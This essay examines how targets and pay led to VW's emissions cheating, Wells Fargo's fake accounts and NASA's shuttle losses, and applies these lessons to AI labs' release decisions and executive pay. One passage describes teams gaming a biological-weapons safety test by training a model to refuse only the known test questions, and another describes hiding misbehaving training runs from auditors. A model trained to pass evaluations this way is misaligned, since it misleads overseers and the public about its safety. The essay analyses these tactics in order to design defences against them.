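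American regulators test emissions by running a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. VW's software recognized the sequence and switched the car into a mode that met the limits. On the road, another mode weakened the emissions controls, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed. Audi, a VW subsidiary, cheated with its three-liter engines by injecting less of a cleaning fluid into the exhaust during normal driving. Using more fluid would have required a larger tank, a smaller trunk and more frequent service visits, making the cars harder to sell.

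In May 2006, a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues by email that the function existed purely to beat the test and that the American project absolutely could not use it. That fall, junior engineers, with their supervisors' support, took their objections to a head of engine development for the VW brand. In November, after hearing an explanation of the software, this manager decided to continue and told the people in the room, in substance, not to get caught. Those people could reasonably conclude that the launch was fixed and that management's main worry was discovery.

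In 2012 some of the cars began to break down. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system, and explained this to two senior managers in separate meetings. Each manager told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate the software. The engineers then made the cheating software detect tests more precisely. Cars would start in road mode, and the software would check whether the steering wheel was turning, because drivers don't steer during tests on rollers. Some employees raised concerns again, but a senior manager approved the change in April 2013. VW later added it to customers' cars during maintenance and described the update as an improvement.

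The fraud was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University tested cars on real roads. VW employees learned of the results in March 2014 and gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. In August 2015 an employee defied instructions and told California's regulator that some cars treated emissions differently when tested on rollers. VW admitted the cheating two weeks later. The software was in about 585,000 cars sold in the United States. German prosecutors put the worldwide total at more than nine million, according to AWP's *Abschliessender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*.

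### What VW's leaders knew

The plea agreement establishes that heads of engine development knew about the software from 2006, but not that the management board knew, because it defines the "supervisors" it describes as senior employees below that board. In calculating the fine, prosecutors did assume that someone among the high-level personnel had "participated in, condoned, or was willfully ignorant of the offense", but VW did not accept that analysis.

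Martin Winterkorn, VW's chief executive, resigned within days of the scandal becoming public. Prosecutors allege that he knew about the illegal software by May 2014, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Acusado na investigação do diesel*. He denies any criminal responsibility. A court has suspended his trial because of his health, so it has not ruled on the allegation.

It is also hard to establish how far fear of Winterkorn kept people quiet. The facts VW admitted include managers overruling repeated objections, but no threats against the objectors. Either fear or ambition could explain why no objection is known to have reached the board. In a trial that opened in March 2026, prosecutors alleged that the defendants wanted to raise VW's profits to gain through their salaries and bonuses, according to AWP's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*.

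VW paid more than $20 billion in penalties and compensation in the United States, including a $2.8 billion criminal fine, according to dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Urteile im VW-Skandal* reported that a former head of diesel engine development was sentenced to four and a half years in prison and a former head of powertrain electronics to two years and seven months. The other two, including a former board member for development, received suspended sentences. During the trial, engineers said they had warned of the consequences, while their bosses said nobody had ever mentioned illegality. All four convictions are under appeal.

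Rupert Stadler, Audi's former chief executive, received a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and had to pay €1.1 million. His conviction is final. More than eleven years after the scandal broke, another trial opened in Braunschweig against six former VW managers and employees, with hearings scheduled until December 2028.

### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Wells Fargo's branches had to sell more products every year, especially to existing customers. Four of the bank's directors investigated with a law firm's help, and their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) found that leaders of the branch network, the Community Bank, often knew their sales goals were unattainable. People at the bank called the goals "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them.

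The Community Bank divided these goals among regions and branches, ranked employees against one another and updated their scorecards daily. In early 2012 a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. Strong sellers also won promotions. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed two lines, and each branch manager ran between them to report the number of sales on a whiteboard. Managers in Arizona called branches several times a day. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, held up Arizona's leader as a model and sent other regional leaders to study her methods.

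Wells Fargo staff feared for their jobs. The Nation Thailand's 2020 article *Wells Fargo reaches $3 billion settlement with DOJ, SEC over fake-accounts scandal* quotes an employee, who had written to the chief executive's office in 2013, as having had "less stress in the 1991 Gulf War than working for Wells Fargo." Witnesses told the directors that managers sometimes dismissed or transferred people for missing their goals, though the investigation did not establish how many.

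Growth targets also made low-quality sales accumulate. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products in a year, and customers have no use for 200 of them. If next year's goal is 5 percent higher and real demand stays at 800, the branch has to sell 250 useless products to reach 1,050, 25 percent more than the year before.

Some bankers opened accounts without customers' permission or forged their signatures. Employees also cheated on measures meant to protect quality. When the bank began to reward branches for new accounts that contained real deposits, some bankers moved customers' money into the accounts to make them look active. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that bankers might have opened without permission and funded this way. Other employees entered false phone numbers so that dissatisfied customers would not receive a survey.

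The fraud exposed Wells Fargo to enormous risk but barely improved the figure that executives cared about. At the end of 2013, the bank's cross-selling measure stood at 6.16. The directors' consultants found that removing every unfunded or potentially unauthorized account they had identified would have lowered it by at most 0.04 in any quarter, which is less than 1 percent. An executive therefore could not have detected the problem by watching the results.

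### Dismissals at the bottom

Wells Fargo had early warnings. In 2004 an internal investigator projected 680 cases of sales manipulation for the year, up from 63 in 2000. Tolstedt herself wrote to John Stumpf, the future chief executive, that paying bankers for sales per day alone was "asking for trouble."

Wells Fargo responded mainly by training staff and dismissing those it caught. It dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016 but kept its sales goals in place. Between 2011 and 2015, only nine people senior to a branch manager lost their jobs or resigned after an investigation into sales violations, and the most senior was two levels above a branch manager.

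Regional leaders challenged the goals. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told Tolstedt's team that the goals encouraged poor sales and ethical violations. The team saw such objections as attempts to bargain for easier goals or cover up bad management. When Tolstedt learned that Stevens had also spoken to the bank's chief risk officer, she told Stevens to stop talking to him and to others outside the Community Bank. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals across the Community Bank. Managers reported 230 dismissals but not the total, which was 1,327 for 2014 alone.

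The board did not penalize its top executives until after September 8, 2016, when settlements with regulators made the number of dismissals public. These are the main amounts in the directors' report:

| Person or group | What the board took | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf, chief executive | Share awards he had not yet received | About $41 million |
| John Stumpf | Pay from March 2016 | About $28 million |
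| Carrie Tolstedt | Share awards she had not yet received | $19 million |
| Carrie Tolstedt | Stock options | About $47.3 million |
| Eight other senior executives | 2016 bonuses and part of a 2014 share award | About $32 million |

Including smaller items, the total came to more than $180 million. Strictly, a clawback recovers money that a company has already paid, though people often use the word for all of these amounts. Of the amounts in the table, only Stumpf's $28 million clearly fits the strict definition. Canceling future awards is easier because the company still holds them.

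Wells Fargo ended its product sales goals in October 2016, and Stumpf resigned that month. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, brought cases against eleven former executives and barred Stumpf from banking. The regulator collected more than $43 million from them, although American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reported that the final case ended without a payment.

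In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from increasing its assets until it improved its governance and risk management. The penalty limited growth, which the bank's leaders had been unwilling to give up. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on June 3, 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended the rest of the enforcement action in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

### The defense that a few employees broke the rules

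Both companies had made written commitments that their employees violated. VW's applications to American regulators included a signed assurance that it had tested its vehicles "in accordance with good engineering practice". After VW pleaded guilty, a spokeswoman said the misconduct "went against all of the values Volkswagen holds so dear", The Local reported. Wells Fargo had a statement called *Vision & Values*, an ethics hotline and sales integrity training. But one of its district managers told a new employee to do "whatever it took to meet numbers unless it was downright unethical." This technically forbade cheating, but a new employee would have had little doubt that the sales numbers came first.

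In late 2013 Stumpf learned that Wells Fargo was dismissing about 1 percent of Community Bank staff each year for sales violations, and he took this to mean that the other 99 percent were behaving properly. In May 2015, after Los Angeles sued the bank, he wrote to a colleague, "This is not systemic." He had a point, in that most employees faced the same goals without being caught cheating, and those who forged signatures were responsible for what they did.

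However, the 1 percent covered only the employees the bank caught, and it caught another 1 percent every year. Over five years, the bank dismissed the equivalent of about one employee in 20. Misconduct also rose and fell with the pressure. The share of new accounts with real deposits fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, as the goals became harder to meet. By 2016 it had passed 95 percent, after the bank lowered the goals and watched sales more closely. From 2008 the share was below average every January, when the bank ran a special sales campaign. A few dishonest employees would be unlikely to produce that pattern, since they work there all year.

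The directors who investigated Wells Fargo also had a stake in the findings. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called such reports only nominally independent. The directors released theirs two weeks before shareholders voted on whether to keep them, and an influential adviser to shareholders had opposed all four who supervised it, so they had a reason to emphasize how little managers had told them. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, and her lawyers rejected the findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017). But the directors relied heavily on emails and account data, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* also said that unrealistic sales goals led thousands of employees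 into misconduct.

The VW managers who approved the software knew what it did, so they cannot plead ignorance, though Winterkorn might still be able to. Even if he knew nothing, VW's leaders had made the American diesel project so important that managers several levels below the top committed fraud rather than report that it had failed.

### A test for AI labs

Both cases suggest asking which target nobody at an AI lab is allowed to miss, and what happens to a person who says the lab can't meet it safely.

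The target that employees feel they cannot miss may not be the one executives mention most. It could be a release date, a revenue forecast or matching a rival's new model. Outsiders can look for it as employees do, by checking which goal the lab put first the last few times two conflicted. OpenAI's decision to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that this date, at least, could be moved. A lab that always meets its dates should be able to name one it would have missed if a safety test had gone badly.

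To answer the second question, an outsider should ask whether the objection changed the date, the product or the staffing, and whether the person who raised it could reach someone who did not depend on the target. Checking whether the lab fires its critics is not enough. Neither the engineers who objected at VW in 2006 nor Stevens at Wells Fargo is known to have lost a job for objecting. Their superiors listened but kept the targets, which was enough to teach colleagues that objecting was pointless.

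If the launch date cannot move and the model must pass a safety test, people will be tempted to improve the test result without making the model safer. A team might train a model to refuse the exact questions used to test whether it helps with biological weapons, while the model still gives useful answers to slightly different questions. The team could do this without intending fraud, since it could describe the work as fixing the failures the test had found. VW's cars passed their emissions test because engineers knew the sequence of speeds in advance, and researchers exposed the cheating by driving the cars on ordinary roads. A lab can get a similar check by letting outside testers use questions its own staff have never seen.

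## Paying executives for safety

Wells Fargo's bankers learned from their bonuses that sales came first, so an obvious remedy is to base bonuses partly on safety. Many companies now do this for their top executives. EHS Daily Advisor's *Incentivizing Safety* (2015) reported that more than 90 percent of energy and utility companies had linked executive pay to environmental, health and safety measures since April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people.

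### How the bonus works

A typical plan starts with a target amount, which the executive receives if the year goes as planned. The board's compensation committee chooses several metrics, such as revenue and the injury rate, and gives each a weight. Each metric has a threshold, below which it pays nothing, and a maximum, above which it pays no more.

The compensation committee usually keeps some discretion, so it can pay less than the bonus formula gives. A prospectus template from the law firm Cooley, *Executive Compensation*, describes bonuses as depending on company goals "as determined by our compensation committee". BP, which owned the well beneath Deepwater Horizon, paid its top executive no bonus for 2010. A board can also cancel share awards or claw back pay, as Wells Fargo's did.

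Suppose the head of product at an AI lab has a target bonus of $1 million, with 90 percent depending on revenue and 10 percent on finishing every safety test before release. If she waits for a test that is running late, revenue reaches its target and she receives the full $1 million. If she launches without it, the safety part pays nothing, but the extra sales raise the revenue part to 150 percent of its target. Launching early loses her $100,000 for safety but gains her $450,000 for revenue, though other bonus designs would change her choice.

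| Role of safety in the bonus | If she waits | If she skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of the total | $1 million | $1.35 million |
| 30 percent of the total | $1 million | $1.05 million |
| A failure halves the whole bonus | $1 million | $750,000 |
| A failure cancels the whole bonus | $1 million | Nothing |

In this example, safety would need a weight of more than a third before she earned more by waiting. Halving or canceling the bonus works immediately, but it also gives her more reason to hide a skipped test. Her shares may matter more than any of these designs. If she owns $50 million of the lab's stock, a launch that raises the price by 2 percent earns her as much as her target bonus.

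The weight given to safety in an executive's bonus also affects staff who will never receive that bonus. If they learn that safety counts for a tenth of their boss's bonus and revenue for the rest, they may take this as a fairly exact measure of her priorities.

### The evidence on injuries

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in OSH* (2026), the full report of RAND Europe's review, calls the evidence on financial incentives mixed and advises caution in recommending them. Its main evidence in favor is a study with more than 31,000 observations, which it says found fewer recorded injuries where chief executives' pay depended on injury metrics.

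That study is *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (Haga, Huhtamäki and Sundvik, 2022), and the main result in its abstract is about power, not pay. Workplaces had fewer injuries and illnesses when the chief executive's authority came from a formal position in the company and, according to the review, more when the chief executive was a founder or owner. Any finding about pay was probably secondary, so it deserves less weight than the sample size suggests.

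*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a conference paper, found fewer injuries where executives' pay depended on safety performance and more where their bonuses responded more strongly to company performance. SafeWork NSW's *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders phase 1 report* examined a sample of Australia's 200 largest listed companies. It found better safety outcomes where executive pay took account of safety, where boards had more independent directors, and where they had a committee on social responsibility. A company that already cares about safety might adopt all of these practices, so the pay may not have caused the difference in safety.

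Research on boards has the same problem. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024) describes a study in which companies that gained independent directors became safer and more likely to include safety targets in the chief executive's contract. Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say* reports that injuries fell by 9 to 10 percent of the average rate. But these companies also spent more on safety, which could explain the whole improvement.

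The conference paper found that independent boards had the opposite effect. It studied companies that had to change their boards after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US corporate governance law. Injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards, and those companies became less likely to tie pay to safety. In both studies, though, safety-linked pay was associated with lower injury rates.

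The form of an executive's other pay may matter as much as a safety bonus. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Suppose an executive can buy at $20. A cautious plan will take the share price to $30, while a risky one has an even chance of taking it to $50 or $5. The risky plan is worse for shareholders, because it leads to an average price of $27.50. But the executive makes an average of $15 per option from the risky plan and only $10 from the cautious one, because she doesn't have to buy if the price falls to $5.

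"Vega" is the sensitivity of an executive's wealth to swings in the share price. The conference paper found more injuries where vega was higher. The University of Exeter Business School reports that each one-standard-deviation increase in a chief executive's vega was associated with 6.7 percent more workplace violations and 5.5 percent higher penalties. The underlying study, *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*, also found that companies with many violations were more profitable, which may explain why boards keep granting pay that raises vega.

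Deferred pay seems to have the opposite effect. The RAND Europe review cites Wu and colleagues (2023), who analyzed more than 30,000 yearly observations of American companies. Injuries were less common at companies whose chief executives had more of their wealth in pensions and other pay that they would lose if the company failed. The relationship was stronger at companies with government contracts, which have more to lose from a poor safety record.

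The review also links performance-focused incentives to higher injury rates. One of the two studies it cites for this mainly analyzed the annual reports of Australian construction companies, which is a poor way to measure injuries.

### Fewer injuries or fewer reports

Most of these studies use recorded injuries, and the RAND Europe review cites research showing that bonuses based on past injuries can encourage underreporting.

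Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and its workers report 80 of them. The company then introduces a safety bonus for its managers. Better precautions reduce the number of injuries to 90, but workers now feel pressure to keep quiet, so they report only 54. Recorded injuries have fallen by about a third, while real injuries have fallen by a tenth. A researcher who saw only the records would greatly overestimate the bonus's benefit.

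The temptation to underreport injuries is greatest near a threshold. If a plant's managers lose the safety part of their bonus at the tenth recordable injury, and a worker cuts his hand when the count is at nine, they may press him to accept just a bandage so that the injury doesn't have to be recorded.

Some managers have committed fraud to collect safety bonuses. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reported that a former safety manager at Stone & Webster Construction was convicted on eight counts. He had falsified injury records at three nuclear power plants so that the company could collect more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses. Since the end of 2016, a rule has prohibited American employers from discouraging workers who want to report injuries. SHRM's *Viewpoint* explains that regulators were concerned about incentive programs that cause underreporting, and it urges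 companies to check their executive bonus plans for this problem.

Researchers can partly separate the two effects by looking at harm that is hard to hide, such as deaths and hospital admissions. If recorded cuts and sprains fall by half after a bonus begins while amputations stay level, more minor injuries are probably going unreported. The penalties in the Exeter research are also harder for a company to manipulate than its own injury log, though they depend on how often inspectors visit.

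Paying for precautions also reduces the incentive to hide injuries. *Viewpoint* quotes Jeff Ross, whose company sells employee award programs, on the difference between lagging indicators, such as past accidents, and leading indicators, which measure work done to prevent them. A leading indicator could be the share of safety inspections completed on time. Managers can fake this figure too, by signing off inspections that never happened, but an auditor can detect a faked inspection more easily than an unreported injury.

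### When the injury rate misses a disaster

A bonus based on injury rates can reward executives in a disastrous year, even if every injury is reported honestly. Suppose a drilling company with 20,000 workers records 200 injuries in one year. The next year, one of its rigs explodes, killing 11 people and injuring 17, the same toll as on Deepwater Horizon, but the rest of the company records only 150 injuries. The total is 178, so the injury rate falls by 11 percent and the bonus would pay out.

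The rate counts a death and a broken wrist as one case each. It also excludes the oil spilled into the sea and the condition of equipment on the company's other rigs. The compensation committee could cancel the bonus at its discretion, but only after the explosion. To influence executives beforehand, the plan would have to measure precautions against explosions, such as pressure tests and repairs to shut-off valves.

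A second *Incentivizing Safety* article from EHS Daily Advisor relays suggestions to make safety-linked pay work better by tying a larger share of executives' pay to safety and including safety in long-term awards as well as annual bonuses. It adds that nobody has firm data on how large a share would be enough. Long-term awards are better suited to rare disasters than annual bonuses are, because the board can still cancel them if a bad decision causes harm three years later.

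### Executive pay at Anthropic

Anthropic filed a prospectus on October 26, 2026, for its planned stock market listing. According to Financial Express's report on the filing, chief executive Dario Amodei received about $17.96 million in 2025. That included a salary of $654,167, $4.03 million in stock options, and $9.26 million in restricted stock units, which become shares once he meets certain conditions. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and his sister, received the same salary and equity.

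Financial Express reports that the executives receive the stock units gradually, and only after the registration of the company's shares takes effect. It mentions no safety condition, though a newspaper summary could leave out a minor term. The clawback policy it describes lets the company recover pay after correcting its financial accounts. That policy would not cover a chief executive who released a model before its safety tests were finished.

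The 2025 packages listed for the Amodeis and for Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, include no annual cash bonus, so the 10 percent safety weight in the earlier example would have nothing to apply to. To link their pay to safety, Anthropic would have to attach a condition to their shares.

Those shares already give the Amodeis a strong interest in the company's value. At the end of 2025, each held 1,717,000 unvested stock units worth about $30.3 million. A 5 percent move in the share price would change that amount by $1.5 million, more than twice their salaries for the year. In 2026, each received more units and options to buy 1,431,490 shares at $17.66 per share.

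This interest could favor safety or work against it. A serious accident would probably lower the share price, and so might a long delay to an important model. Executives also can't lose more on their shares than the shares are worth. If an accident did $2 trillion of damage to the public and destroyed a company worth $1 trillion, its shareholders would bear only part of the cost. The Amodeis' options give them a further reason to take risks.

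Anthropic's directors have some reason to weigh more than stockholders' financial interests. The company is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance those interests against its purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust's chair, Neil Shah, receives a fixed annual fee. The directors, however, will be paid mostly in stock, with annual awards of $325,000 on top of $100,000 in cash. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs the compensation committee, which would decide on any safety condition for executive pay.

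If Anthropic dismisses Dario or Daniela Amodei without cause, the severance is two years' salary and an extra year of vesting on some awards. A safety-minded board might therefore want to define cause to include overriding a required test.

The AI blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety when addressing investors. Tying the founders' shares to a safety condition would be one way to show that willingness, provided they could lose money by failing to meet it.

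### What a lab could measure

Choosing a safety condition for executive pay is difficult because AI labs have no equivalent of the injury rate. Paying executives for disclosing few safety incidents would reward them for cutting back the monitoring that finds incidents, while paying them for disclosing many would encourage trivial reports. A better measure might be the share of known incidents that the lab found and disclosed before any outsider did. But a lab could raise that share by making its models harder for outside researchers to study.

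A lab could instead pay executives for keeping its published safety commitments. But the same executives help write those commitments, and they could replace a promise to complete a specific set of tests with a promise to "conduct appropriate testing." They could also hide an important failure among easy successes. A lab that publishes 19 new policy documents on time but skips testing whether its model can help someone build biological weapons has kept 95 percent of its 20 commitments. The board could set the list of commitments at the start of the year, decide which failures would cost executives the whole award, and count any later weakening of a commitment as a failure.

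Findings from outside auditors would be harder to manipulate, and thezvi reports that Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company. But if executives earn more when auditors find fewer problems, they will prefer lenient auditors and narrow audits. They might show the auditors the finished model but not the training runs in which it misbehaved. It would be safer to pay them for fixing serious problems quickly, and to let the auditors decide which problems are serious and when they are fixed. Someone whose pay does not depend on the result should choose the auditors and decide what they can access.

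Any of these measures would probably influence a head of product more than a founder. An executive with few shares has good reason to care about losing a $1 million bonus, but a founder with a large fortune in company stock may hardly notice. To influence founders, a board would have to put a substantial part of their shares at risk for several years. That is much harder when the founders control most of the shareholder votes, as they will at Anthropic on most matters.

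## How NASA's managers handled engineers' warnings

Putting an executive's shares at risk makes her more careful only about dangers she knows about. NASA lost the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, each with seven astronauts aboard. Both times, engineers had worried about the damage that destroyed the shuttle. The officials who could have acted either never heard about these worries or heard that colleagues had settled the matter.

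### The joint and the cold

Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters built from steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint between segments. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), the official inquiry into *Challenger*, explains how a joint failed. When a booster ignited, gas pressure opened a small gap in the joint within six-tenths of a second, and the O-rings had to spring outward to fill it. A compressed ring springs back about five times as readily at 75°F as at 30°F. At *Challenger*'s launch, the coldest part of the failed joint was about 28°F. Smoke came from the joint within a second of ignition, and the leaking gas later destroyed the main fuel tank.

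Engineers had known since a 1977 test that the gap opened. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote after the test that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. In 1979 he drafted a memo in which the position of the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, was described as "completely unacceptable". A copy went to George Hardy, who then ran the booster project, but the Rogers Commission found no reply to the memo.

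In November 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. As the damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable. After further damage in 1985, Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches. Lawrence Mulloy, its booster manager, then waived it six times in a row.

### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

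On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would fall to the low 20s overnight. No shuttle had flown with its O-rings below 53°F. In a first call with NASA, Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until noon or later the next day. A second call began at 8:45 p.m. and included 34 people across three sites: Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the launch site.

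Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, argued that cold would harden the rings and make them seal more slowly. On the 53°F flight, gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it black. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked too. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked much more, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how the rings behaved in the cold.

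A comparison of all the flights would have helped him. The Commission later found heat damage to O-rings on all three launches below 61°F before *Challenger*, but on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all three cold launches would be among the seven damaged flights out of 24 is about 2 percent. Picking the 61°F cutoff afterward makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was, but comparing all the flights was still a better argument than comparing two.

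Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Hardy, by then a deputy director at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy challenged the data and, by several accounts, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later testified that he had objected to adding a temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

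Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly testified that Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, opened by saying they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint on a notepad for the managers and stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease and also gave up. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Boisjoly recalled no engineer speaking in favor of launching.

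The managers reasoned that the first O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the second would seal if the first did not. But Marshall had accepted in 1982 that the second ring no longer worked as a backup once the joint opened. It could help only in the first fraction of a second, and Boisjoly feared that cold would delay the seal past that point.

When the call resumed, Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol manager in charge of boosters, read out the case for launching. Mulloy asked him to send it in writing.

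The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Three participants disputed this. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, Hardy said anyone had been free to speak, and Mason said Hardy's remark had made little difference to him. Lund's testimony, however, supports the Commission's view. He said Marshall had always made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly, but that evening he found himself trying to prove the motor would fail.

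### Who was not told

Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, had suggested before the main call that Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, be told about Thiokol's concerns. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, told the Commission that he made the decision not to tell Aldrich.

| Official | Position | What he knew before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Mulloy | Booster manager, Marshall | Heard Thiokol's objection in full |
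| Stanley Reinartz | Shuttle projects manager, Marshall | Heard Thiokol's objection in full |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall | That some at Thiokol had advised against a cold launch, and that the issue was resolved |
| Arnold Aldrich | Shuttle program manager | Nothing about the objection |
| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight at NASA headquarters | Nothing about the objection |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing about the objection |

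Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich late that night and discussed rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the argument over whether the boosters would work. Mulloy later told the Commission that the O-ring question belonged at his level and that Thiokol had resolved it. General Kutyna, a member of the Commission, replied that if he had spent two hours arguing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

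Lucas said he would have objected had he known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Thomas said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the recommendation. Both men said this after seven people had died, so their accounts deserve some skepticism. But if Reinartz had told Aldrich, someone outside Marshall would have had to decide what to do about the cold.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

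Managers and engineers also disagreed about how dangerous the shuttle was in general. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

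The engineers disagreed about how likely the main engines were to fail. Those at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, those at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. NASA management again claimed 1 in 100,000.

Managers often defended a flight by pointing to earlier successes, but even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, there was a 79 percent chance that all 24 earlier flights would return safely. Damaged O-rings were better evidence than safe landings because they showed that the equipment was not working as designed.

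The worst O-ring erosion had gone only a third of the way to failure, and Feynman was especially critical of the claim that this gave the O-rings a "safety factor of three." A bridge built to carry three times its expected load has a safety factor of three. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

He suggested that managers may have given their figure to assure the government that the shuttle was safe and keep the program funded, or may have sincerely believed it because they had so little idea of what their engineers thought.

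### The foam strike on Columbia

*Columbia* took off on January 16, 2003. Just over a minute later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Nobody noticed until staff reviewed the launch photographs the next day, according to NASA (2013).

Foam had hit shuttles before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA*, a chapter of the official report, says the shuttle's designers considered foam loss dangerous because parts of the heat protection were soft enough to mark with a thumbnail. But shuttles kept returning safely, and managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10 percent of the flights for which the Board had visible evidence. When it happened on a flight the previous fall, managers did not classify it as an in-flight anomaly, a classification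 that would have required them to resolve the problem before flying again. NASA's booster project had likewise not logged O-ring erosion as an anomaly.

Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Spaceflight Now, reproducing the Board's account, reports three requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. One request went to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to arrange military imaging and agreed to look into it. Another came through a contractor's manager. The team of engineers analyzing the strike sent its own request through the engineering department, outside the mission's chain of command.

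The chair of the mission management team, which ran the flight from day to day, heard that someone wanted images and tried to find out who had a formal requirement for them. She did not ask the engineers analyzing the strike. The managers she consulted knew of no requirement, so she ended the effort, although the military had already begun to respond. The engineers took this as a refusal. They could have tried again by showing that the images were mandatory, but that required evidence of serious damage, which they had hoped to get from the images. One engineer wrote an email warning of grave hazards but never sent it.

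Without pictures, the team relied on a computer model based on tests with far smaller pieces of debris. The engineers concluded that the shuttle could probably return safely, but their analysis had large uncertainties. One of the slides they presented had a reassuring title and mentioned the difference in size only near the bottom. The Board later criticized NASA for using slides instead of technical papers.

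A manager then summarized the analysis aloud for the mission management team, leaving out most of the uncertainty. The chair asked for confirmation that the foam posed no danger to the flight, received it, and moved on. She had said at an earlier meeting that there was not much anyone could do about damage anyway. NASA later studied this at the Board's request and found that a rescue by another shuttle would have been risky but might have been possible if managers had discovered the damage early. On February 1, hot gas entered the wing through its damaged front edge as *Columbia* returned, and the shuttle broke apart.

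The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

### Having to prove danger

In both cases, engineers had to prove that a flight was dangerous, whereas NASA's procedures normally required someone to prove that it was safe. If engineers think a seal has a one in ten chance of failing, they can stop a launch that requires proof of safety, but not one that goes ahead unless they prove danger, because the seal would probably hold. Even with perfect knowledge, Boisjoly could not have proved that cold made joints fail, since five of *Challenger*'s six field joints held. An AI lab that releases a model unless its testers can show it is dangerous has shifted the burden of proof in the same way.

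The same thing happened on the morning of *Challenger*'s launch. Ice covered much of the launch tower, and Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, feared that pieces would damage the heat shield. Its vice president told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's engineering director at the launch site did not take this as a vote against launching, because it did not sound like Rockwell's usual objections. The ice did not cause the accident. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but also thought NASA appeared to be asking a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe.

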